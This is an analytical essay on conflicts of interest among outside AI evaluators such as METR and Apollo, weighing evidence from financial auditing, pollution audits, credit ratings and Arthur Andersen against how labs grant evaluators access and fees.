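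Their explanation starts from research showing that people with a stake in the answer concentrate on facts that support the conclusion they want, and examine unwelcome facts more critically than welcome ones. An AI evaluator hoping for a reassuring report might rerun a test that went badly, in case a bug caused the result, but accept the first result of a test that went well. Each rerun would be good practice, but the mistakes left uncaught would mostly favour the lab.

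Moore and colleagues identify three things that give financial auditors a stake in pleasing their clients. Managers hire and fire them, many auditors later take jobs with clients, and audit firms sell clients other services. By 1999 those other services brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70% of their profits. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Moore and colleagues concede that the evidence linking hiring and firing to worse audits is indirect, and that researchers disagree about whether consulting fees make audits worse, with some studies finding no effect.

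DeAngelo's argument about size needs a qualification. A firm may not need any particular client, but the career of the partner in charge of an account can depend on that client. Even if Anthropic's business is a tiny share of Accenture's revenue, it may be most of some Accenture managers' work.

Small concessions can also grow. Moore and colleagues give the example of an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor accepts a clear breach in the hope that the client will fix it, and by the fourth the two are hiding it together. An evaluator that reviews one lab's models year after year could make similar concessions if it judged each model against what it had accepted in the previous one.

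Auditors may also risk giving in to a client when, by DeAngelo's calculation, honesty would cost them less on average. Moore and colleagues note that people facing a choice between a certain loss and a gamble on a larger one tend to gamble. Suppose the evaluator with four equal clients faces a 40% chance of exposure. Giving in would cost it $1.2 million on average, while honesty would cost $1 million. But honesty means losing the client for sure, while giving in leaves a 60% chance of losing nothing, and many people would take that chance.

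At hearings in 2000, members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, looked for an email or memo proving that an auditor had knowingly cheated. Lobbyists replied that there was no evidence of consulting work tainting a single audit. Moore and colleagues answer that auditors who are unaware of their bias would never write such a memo. This also makes the theory that bias is unconscious hard to test from documents, because unbiased and unknowingly biased auditors leave similar records. A better test is to change whom the auditor works for and see whether the judgement changes.

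### Changing whom the auditor works for

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments. The first used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, with five years' experience on average. Each read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether a company's proposed treatment complied with the rules. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the others that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into the company.

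Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor (p = 0.037). The first group also valued the company's accounts more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The effect is modest, but the researchers had done little to produce it. There was no real client, nobody's pay depended on the answers, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The auditors had also recently joined from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and several worried about how that reflected on them, so if anything they had reason to be strict.

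The experiment had no neutral condition, which leaves some doubt about which group was biased. An auditor working for a nervous investor might be harsher than the evidence justifies. The experiment also gave little support to a related idea from the 2006 paper, that people are more willing to accept a slanted proposal from someone else than to make it themselves. Some auditors worked out their own answer before judging the company's, but this made no significant difference.

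The second experiment tested the effect of money directly, using 112 members of the public in groups of four. In each group, one person wanted to buy a fictional company, one wanted to sell it, and each had an adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million set by a panel of experts, so they had a financial reason to drop their client's point of view.

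Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, though both groups had read the same information.

The researchers also varied how the advisers earned their money:

- Some received a fixed $9.
- Some received $3 plus a payment that rose as their client got a better price.
- Some received $3 plus up to $10 of "future business", which the client could award or withhold afterwards.

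On DeAngelo's theory, the future-business group should have been the most biased. But the payment scheme had no significant effect on the private estimates, and advisers on a fixed fee also favoured their clients. This is a serious problem for the view that the prospect of future income causes the bias. It suggests that people can become biased by working for one side, however they are paid.

The result does not rule out an effect of money. Only 56 people played advisers, divided among three schemes, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A chance of getting $10 is also very different from a contract that pays people's salaries. Unlike evaluators, whose job is to be impartial from the start, the advisers were there to help a client.

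In the third experiment, every adviser received a fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well advisers knew their clients. Some never met their client, some sat beside them, and some chatted with them first. Sellers' advisers again gave higher private estimates than buyers' advisers ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and closeness made no significant difference.

Advisers underestimated their own bias. In the second experiment, sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought theirs had lowered them by about $0.1 million. Those effects would explain a gap of $1 million between the two groups' estimates, but the actual gap was nearly $8 million. Malmendier and Schmidt's students, by contrast, guessed almost exactly how often they had served their clients. Perhaps people notice when a gift has swayed them but not when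 a role has. If so, we would learn little by asking evaluators whether a lab's fee has influenced them.

In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, people playing auditors also showed self-serving bias, but it disappeared when they belonged to groups that put social pressure on members to conform to the group's goals. This is evidence against the 1997 claim by Bazerman and two colleagues that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to remain objective under the usual arrangements.

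### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence from a real audit market comes from a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year, and each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

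The audit system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

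The trial covered all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
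- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the trial, the researchers also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system, which showed how honest ordinary audits were. For airborne particles, auditors placed 73% of factories just below the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the law.

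The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some readings were still suspicious. For particles, auditors reported 39% of factories as just below the limit, while the re-checks found 14% there.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at factories under the new system than at factories that had hired them directly, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

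The new system also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The size of this reduction is somewhat uncertain, because it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of a few very high readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, since the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest factories. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, largely for extreme violations.

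Gratitude is a poor explanation for how auditors behaved under either system. Under the old one, factories paid a low price for a convenient report, which gave auditors little reason to be grateful. Auditors in the new system were also unlikely to have been honest out of gratitude for better pay. The researchers estimated that honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per factory, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one.

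### What the trial cannot separate

The trial does not show that changing who pays is enough to make auditors honest. The new system combined randomly assigned auditors, central payment and re-checks, and later added accuracy bonuses. Duflo and colleagues say they cannot measure the effect of each part separately. They had too few factories to test the parts one by one, and they doubted that some would work alone. For example, if a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories could keep choosing lenient ones.

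Two pieces of evidence suggest that other parts of the package mattered. When the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, although the source of their pay had not changed. Auditors who had recently been re-checked on a reading also became more accurate at factories under the old system, where the factory still chose and paid them. Both comparisons are weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise them. But they fit DeAngelo's formula, in which a higher chance of exposure can make auditors more honest even if their clients keep all the power to hire and pay them.

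Inspecting the factories more often was less clearly effective. In a report to a research funder, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a separate part of the project that doubled government inspections from two to four a year. In a preliminary analysis, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The estimated fall from the audit reform was larger, but the difference could be due to chance.

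Duflo and colleagues also point out that under the old system in Gujarat, an auditor known for leniency could expect more business, since factories wanted reports that kept them out of trouble. AI labs may want more credible evaluations than that, because some of their customers and investors care about credibility. Whether a lab rewards honesty or leniency probably depends on who reads the report and how much they know.

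The bigger difference is the kind of dishonesty involved. Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, which a second measurement could expose. An evaluator who describes a real safety failure too mildly has made a debatable judgement, and re-running the test would not correct it. The trial is strong evidence that a market where companies choose and pay their auditors can become corrupt, but weaker evidence about how much fees bias judgements that skilled people could honestly dispute.

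### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings are closer to that kind of judgement. A rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, and two competent analysts can disagree about it. Rating agencies once made their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers, four years after Moody's did. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't easily explain why S&P caught up, because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

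In an earlier summary of the work, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) estimated the increase at about a fifth of a rating category on average for bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. That lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This supports the view that future income matters, in contrast to the adviser experiment, where the form of payment made no clear difference. Rating agencies depend on their clients for years and use the fees to pay their staff, so they may be a better guide to how evaluators behave than a laboratory experiment with payments of a few dollars.

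However, higher ratings are not necessarily biased. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) suggests another explanation, that companies share more private information with an agency they pay. If that information is often reassuring, it could make ratings both higher and more accurate. The study found that agencies became better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers, relative to agencies that charged investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits.

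This is a strong reply, because a rating raised only to please a client shouldn't predict defaults better. It may also explain the pattern Jiang and colleagues found, if private information matters most for weak borrowers. But both explanations could be partly true. An agency might learn more from paying clients, which would make its ratings more accurate overall, and still rate those clients slightly too generously in close cases.

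Later evidence from other kinds of debt points toward bias. According to a summary published by the Review of Finance, agencies gave their most optimistic ratings to whichever class of debt earned them the most. In 2005 they made 2.5 times as much from structured finance, which includes bundles of mortgages, as from corporate bonds, but by 2009 they earned more from corporate bonds. Better private information could explain why one class got higher ratings than another, but it does not obviously explain why the agencies' errors followed their income.

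## The case that reputation and professional rules keep auditors honest

Companies pay for audits because investors and lenders trust the auditor's signature, which loses its value if people suspect that the auditor signs whatever its clients want. People who take this view think that the income an auditor would lose if its leniency were exposed (its "bond", in DeAngelo's terms) is usually large enough to keep it honest.

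The argument about reputation seems to fit AI evaluators well, because a reassuring report helps a lab only if governments, customers and journalists believe it. This would explain why METR turns down lab money, since by taking it METR would lose trust that is worth more than the income.

The Journal of Accountancy (1998) reported on a lawsuit accusing an accounting firm of going along with fraud at a client called Cygne. Judge Kram refused to believe that the firm had risked its reputation, its licence and huge damages to keep an ordinary fee, because that would have been "economically irrational". Kram acknowledged that other judges had decided differently. Philip Laskawy, a former chairman of Ernst & Young, argued similarly in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?* that partners generally would not approve something improper for a large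 fee because their firm's reputation matters too much.

The argument works only for auditors who have a reputation to lose. In a theoretical model by McLennan and Park, auditors with a reputation for honesty charge higher fees and refuse bribes because they fear losing that reputation. Auditors without one accept bribes, because even refusing every bribe would not earn them a good reputation. Most AI evaluators are only a few years old, and a new one could be in the same position as the auditors who accept bribes.

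### Auditors and their largest clients

In *Does size matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) tested whether auditors are more lenient with clients they can't afford to lose. They studied American companies that used one of the Big Five, the largest accounting firms of the time. No client mattered much to a whole firm, but local offices sign the reports, and the average client made up about 8% of its office's business. An office that lost a big client might have to cut jobs and partners' pay.

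The first test used going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. An auditor worried about fees has a reason to withhold the warning, because a client that receives one may leave. In the version of the paper that Francis (2000) sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 224 (9.2%) of the 2,439 companies that had made a loss or were losing cash in 1996 received the warning.

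Important clients received slightly more warnings than similar companies, although the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). If dependence made auditors lenient, these clients should have received fewer. The estimate implies that a client providing 28% of its audit office's business had about an 11% chance of a warning, compared with 9% for a client providing 8%.

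The second test used accruals, the gap between a company's reported profit and the cash it has taken in. A sale recorded before the customer pays creates such a gap. Managers have some freedom over accruals, so unusually large ones can be a sign of profit manipulation. Among 4,952 companies, important clients had smaller unexplained accruals than others, which suggests that their auditors gave them less freedom. Francis told the SEC, which was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients, that auditors were if anything tougher on their large clients.

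Two other studies support this view. *The influence of large clients on office-level auditor oversight* (2007) looked at 562 insurance companies. Struggling insurers tended to set aside too little for future claims, which made them look healthier than they were, but they did this less when they were important to their auditor's local office. *Client Influence and Auditor Independence Revisited* found that auditors were more likely to resign from a risky client when that client was influential. An auditor that resigns gives up the whole fee, so these resignations are hard to explain if fees dominate auditors' decisions.

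Reynolds and Francis measured each client's importance crudely. They estimated its share of fees from the logarithm of its sales, so a company with $1 billion in sales counts only twice as much as one with $1 million. A client's measured importance therefore depends mostly on how many other listed clients its office has. The results held when they left out the smallest and largest offices, but they are weaker evidence about how one dominant client can affect its auditor.

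### The dispute over consulting fees

New rules in 2000 made American companies publish what they paid their auditors, so researchers could study the fees. In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between going-concern opinions and non-audit fees (mostly for consulting and tax work), audit fees or total fees.

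Frankel, Johnson and Nelson reached the opposite conclusion in the same year in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*. They found that companies paying higher non-audit fees had larger unexplained accruals and were more likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts. A company that reports 51 cents a share when analysts expect 50 may have done nothing wrong, but a group of companies that keeps landing just above the forecast has probably been adjusting its figures. Companies paying higher *audit* fees showed fewer of these signs. An earlier version, *Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Non-Audit Services and Earnings Quality*, reported no link between non-audit services and meeting other profit targets, so the evidence was mixed even within the study.

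Both teams could be right, because they measured different things. A going-concern opinion is the auditor's decision, whereas accruals are mainly the company's doing and show at most what the auditor accepted. Accruals are also a poor measure of honesty, since fast growth alone can lead a company to have large accruals and buy a lot of consulting. David Larcker, who worked on a similar study of more than 5,000 company accounts, acknowledged in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners?* that the quality of accounting is difficult to quantify.

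Another difficulty is that fees are not assigned at random. A company in trouble is harder to audit, so its auditor charges more, and it is also more likely to deserve a warning. High fees will then go with more warnings, which can hide any leniency that the fees cause. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* found that struggling manufacturers with higher audit fees received more warnings, but found no link between non-audit fees and warnings. DeFond and colleagues tried to correct for the problem statistically and still found no evidence that fees made auditors more lenient, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

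Results also differ between countries. In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors who earned more from non-audit work gave struggling clients fewer going-concern opinions. This could reflect leniency, or it could mean that auditors who know a company well give fewer false alarms.

Companies also choose their auditors, and may look for one who will give the opinion they want. According to the American Accounting Association, a large study of distressed American companies found that most had engaged in this "opinion shopping". The practice reduced their chance of receiving a going-concern opinion and led to more misstatements in their accounts. This is a problem for the reputation argument because opinion shopping doesn't require any auditor to be dishonest. If three auditors sincerely disagree about a borderline company, the company can hire the most optimistic one. A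 lab could choose among AI evaluators in the same way.

### How much leniency the studies could miss

Going-concern opinions are rare, so a study can find "no significant effect" even when auditors spare some important clients. If the 2,439 struggling companies were split equally into important and unimportant clients, and auditors treated both alike, each group would receive about 112 warnings. If auditors instead spared one in ten of the important clients that deserved a warning, that group would receive about 101, and chance alone often produces a gap of 11 between groups of this size. In a simple comparison like this one, auditors would have to suppress about a quarter of the warnings that important clients deserved before researchers had an even chance of finding a significant difference.

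Statistical controls make the real studies somewhat more sensitive than that, but they may still miss an effect. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes that earlier studies may have found nothing because their measures of audit quality were too weak, and it credits DeFond and colleagues themselves with raising this possibility.

Auditors can also help a client without changing a yes-or-no opinion. They might spend fewer hours on a doubtful item, accept an optimistic forecast or describe a problem more gently. AI evaluators mostly have this kind of discretion, and studies of going-concern opinions would miss nearly all of it.

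Auditors have unusually strong reasons to be honest in going-concern opinions. If a company fails within the year, everyone can see whether its auditor warned them. The studies are good evidence that auditors resist pressure when exposure would be quick and public, but much weaker evidence about judgements that may never be checked against events, such as a mildly worded safety finding.

### Arthur Andersen

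Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Five accounting firms, had about as much reputation to lose as any auditor, and it had plenty of warning. A case study by Auburn University describes how Andersen earned huge profits in the 1990s by selling consulting to companies it also audited. In 1998 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, publicly criticised the practice and recommended new limits. In 2001 Andersen paid a fine to settle a case about its audits of Waste Management, without admitting or denying the allegations.

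*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the energy company Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after disclosing that it had overstated its profits for years. On January 10, 2002, Andersen acknowledged that its employees had destroyed documents about the Enron audit.

*Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) describes how prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice after plea negotiations with the Justice Department broke down, and how a jury convicted the firm in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

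Defenders of the reputation argument can point out that clients left Arthur Andersen within months once it was discredited, and that every other auditor saw this happen. But the threat of losing its reputation had not kept Andersen honest. The firm was punished only after Enron's investors had lost their money, and prosecutors charged it with destroying evidence, not with being too lenient.

It is also unclear how much investors cared about Andersen's reputation. A widely cited study by Chaney and Philipich found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell in the three days after the firm admitted destroying documents, with the largest falls among clients of its Houston office, which had audited Enron. *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* (2008) examined whether other events could explain this result. Houston is a centre of the oil and gas industry,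 so those clients' shares may have fallen for reasons unrelated to their auditor.

It is also unclear whether Andersen was worse than its rivals. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) compared how often large auditors' clients had to correct their published accounts, and found no evidence that Andersen's record differed from the others'. If its rivals were about as careless, only Andersen's reputation suffered for a failing that several firms shared.

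Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which reduced the profession's reliance on reputation. The law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, and it banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. But it left companies paying for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues note that PCAOB inspectors have since repeatedly criticised auditors for carelessness and for ticking boxes in ways that could miss larger problems.

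Andersen's fall also made the threat less credible for other auditors, because it left only four large firms. When New York's attorney general pursued Ernst & Young over its audits of the failed bank Lehman Brothers, Sloan (2010), in *Ernst & Young*, predicted that the firm would not be indicted, because an indictment could destroy the firm and nobody wanted that. Labs and governments might likewise hesitate to drop an AI evaluator over a lenient report, because few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

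### What financial auditors have that AI evaluators lack

Financial auditors work within institutions that took decades to build, and AI evaluators have few of them. Most of the studies above measured how auditors behave with those institutions in place.

| Institution | Auditors of US listed companies | AI evaluators in 2026 | Does the reputation argument need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Investors can sue over a bad audit | Little precedent, and a risk of lawsuits from labs | No, but the audit studies may owe their results to it |
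| Licensing | Auditors need a licence and can lose it | No general licence; Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation | No, though it would help newcomers |
| Inspection of auditors | The PCAOB checks samples of their work | No equivalent body | Yes, unless mistakes come to light some other way |
| Agreed standards | Detailed rules for accounts and audits | Early standards on independence and disclosure, few on how to judge results | Yes, because readers need something to judge a report against |
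| Many clients | Thousands of listed companies | A handful of frontier labs | Yes, unless funders or other readers punish leniency |

Liability could be the most important difference between auditors and AI evaluators for interpreting this evidence. Reynolds and Francis pointed out that if investors sued over a 10% fall in the value of a company like General Motors, the damages would exceed any Big Five firm's annual worldwide revenue. Their results can't show whether auditors were protecting their reputations or avoiding lawsuits. If auditors were mainly avoiding lawsuits, the results are a poor guide to the behavior of AI evaluators, whom the public is unlikely to sue.

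Legal risk may even push AI evaluators towards leniency. Brundage and colleagues worry that a lab could sue an evaluator over an honest report that hurt its products or share price. They propose legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice, while ensuring that the lab or the evaluator remains responsible for any harm.

Reputation can earn trust without a licence, as it does for restaurants and film critics, although customers can judge a meal for themselves. A licence is more useful to a new evaluator whose honesty nobody has yet been able to observe. McLennan and Park's model predicts that such evaluators will take bribes.

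Inspection matters more, because nobody can punish leniency they don't know about. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor could repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This would show where the first evaluator had used discretion. If the second team read the same transcripts and saw a warning sign in something the first had treated as a glitch, the first would have to explain its judgement. The Gujarat trial gives some reason to expect this to help, since auditors there became more accurate after re-checks.

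Re-checking an evaluation requires agreed standards. Otherwise, each side can insist that its own interpretation is reasonable. AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI evaluators, bars payment that depends on an assessment's results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. But the Frontier Model Forum says a lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. Without those standards, readers can't easily tell a lenient evaluator from one that honestly disagrees with its peers.

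The shortage of clients is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. If an evaluator's only income were equal fees from labs, it would need at least seven labs to keep each below 15%, and more than ten to keep each below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work. As with Accenture, though, the other customers may not care about leniency toward a lab.

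The reputation argument also requires evaluators to be named on their reports, as company auditors routinely are, because the public can't stop trusting an evaluator over a lenient report if it doesn't know who wrote it. Brundage and colleagues found that labs' system cards sometimes mention outside testers without identifying them, and that Google DeepMind often did this.

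## The case that access and personal ties matter more than money

An accounting firm that loses a client loses a fee, and can look for another client. METR takes no money from labs, so it has little to lose financially from a harsh report. Critics of today's evaluators reply that labs have other things to give, which don't appear in an evaluator's accounts. Labs decide who sees a model before its release and whom to invite back for the next one. Their staff share offices and friends with evaluators, and labs sometimes hire evaluators or lose staff to them.

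### What labs offer when they offer access

Anyone can pay to use a model once it is on sale, but before then only the lab can provide it. Only the lab has the training records, the internal test results and the staff who can explain them.

The terms of access vary. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model, along with its scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests, but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and on what it knew about earlier models. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. Anthropic had even more power over a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, because it could veto publication.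 It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

By November METR had obtained better terms. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so METR had a lot of discretion in interpreting it, and readers could not check how it had used that discretion.

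OpenAI began a similar programme on November 16, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so all four assessors may hope to be included in a second.

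### Why access is an unusual favour

Access has no market price. An evaluator uneasy about accepting free tokens could use donors' money to pay the full rate for them, but no lab publishes a rate for sitting in on its training decisions. For the same reason, a cap on the value of gifts would be hard to apply to access.

The lab can also take access away, and no other supplier can replace it. OpenAI can't let anyone into Anthropic's training runs. Withdrawing access would have some downside for Anthropic, which has publicly committed to outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. But Anthropic could drop METR and still keep its word, because it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to several other organisations.

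| Favour | Does it have a price? | Can the lab withdraw it? | Can the evaluator replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tokens | Yes, the normal charge | Yes | Yes, with other money |
| Early or internal access | No | Usually | No, though the model itself may go on sale later |
| Desks and equipment in the lab | Roughly | Yes | Yes, but a desk elsewhere offers less contact with staff |
| Friendship with lab staff | No | No, because it belongs to the people involved | No |
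| The prospect of a job | Roughly, the salary | Yes | Partly, at another lab |

Access can also weaken the protection that foundation funding seemed to give. In the earlier example, an evaluator had four lab clients, each worth $1 million, and a $10 million foundation grant. Giving in to Lab A paid only if the chance of exposure was below about 8%. That calculation assumed the foundation would keep funding an evaluator that Lab A had shut out. Suppose instead that the foundation would halve its grant, because it funds the evaluator to look inside labs. Refusing Lab A would then cost $6 million, against $13 million if the evaluator gave in and was exposed, so giving in would pay if the chance of exposure was below about 46%.

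A donor might instead reward an evaluator that a lab had thrown out for being honest. That depends on whether donors think they are paying for the evaluator's access or its independence, which the evaluator may not find out until it has lost one of them.

### Gratitude for past access and fear of losing it

An evaluator might soften a report because it is grateful for the access a lab has given it, or because it is afraid of getting no more. The two motives are easiest to tell apart in extreme cases. Gratitude could still influence an evaluator writing its final report before closing down, even though it has no future access to lose. An evaluator that had to fight for a week of access has little to be grateful for, but may worry a lot about whether the lab will grant access again.

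A contract that guarantees access for several years would reduce an evaluator's fear of losing it, because one harsh report could no longer end the arrangement. It might also make the evaluator more grateful, since the lab would be granting a bigger favour. An evaluator could limit the effect of gratitude by keeping the people who negotiate access away from the people who write the report. A law requiring labs to admit evaluators should help with both problems, because few people feel grateful for something the other side had to provide.

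Gratitude may fade on its own once evaluators take access to each new model for granted, but the fear of losing access probably grows as they hire more people for work that requires the lab's cooperation.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, states that the need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and some of the judgement calls. This is unusually direct evidence, because it concerns a real AI evaluation and comes from the organisation that carried it out. A need for good relationships also sounds closer to fear of losing cooperation than to gratitude.

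The acknowledgement does not show how much, if at all, METR's judgement is biased, though. An evaluator can accommodate a lab by letting it choose a convenient meeting date, which does not bias its judgement, or by describing a danger more mildly than it otherwise would, which does. The effect could also be larger than METR realises, as it was for the advisers in the experiments by Moore and colleagues.

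### Gyges on METR and Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators that labs should embed, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Very Sane AI Newsletter, 2026) that METR could not do that job.

Much of the evidence is public. METR has written that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also counts the free tokens against METR.

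Gyges also traces indirect links through philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR separated. It had also funded a programme at RAND, a policy research organisation, and that programme recently gave METR $10 million.

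Gyges draws several conclusions from these facts, some stronger than others. One is that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. That depends on which METR employees have which ties, and whether those employees work on Anthropic. METR's statement about "some staff" is too general to settle either question.

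Gyges also says that Coefficient Giving probably gave the money to RAND on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits to having no proof. Even if this were true, it would show only that the grantmaker wanted METR to have money, not that anyone wanted METR to go easy on Anthropic. RAND's involvement also puts some distance between the grantmaker and METR.

The staffing point mostly concerns capacity, since a team of thirty-five can miss things without being biased. But a small team also has to depend more on what the lab chooses to show it, which gives the lab more room to select flattering evidence.

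Gyges's most persuasive argument is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, who works for the government and has legal powers. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic has no legal duty to keep giving it access. METR made a similar point about itself in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it wrote that it had not meant to claim to be providing meaningful oversight and described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. Gyges's argument is therefore a stronger objection to Amodei's comparison with banking than to METR's work.

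### Bak-Coleman's map of the AI Evaluator Forum

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman looked at a group of evaluators instead of one: the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page. In September 2026 the forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, urging labs to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, the forum wrote, labs should not own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment or reward depend on what they find.

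All of those conditions concern ownership and money. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also mapped the forum's connections through boards and staff. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was formerly its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters.

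Hedley's career connects an evaluator to a lab, while Dattani's connects two evaluators. A tie between evaluators gives neither a reason to please a lab, but it makes them less useful as checks on each other, because two organisations are more likely to share blind spots if the same people helped to build both.

Bak-Coleman concludes from the map as a whole that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. He says the map is far from exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to build it. It also lacks a comparison. Any twelve organisations in a field this small would probably share funders and former colleagues, and the map can't show whether these twelve are more closely connected than, say, banks and their regulators.

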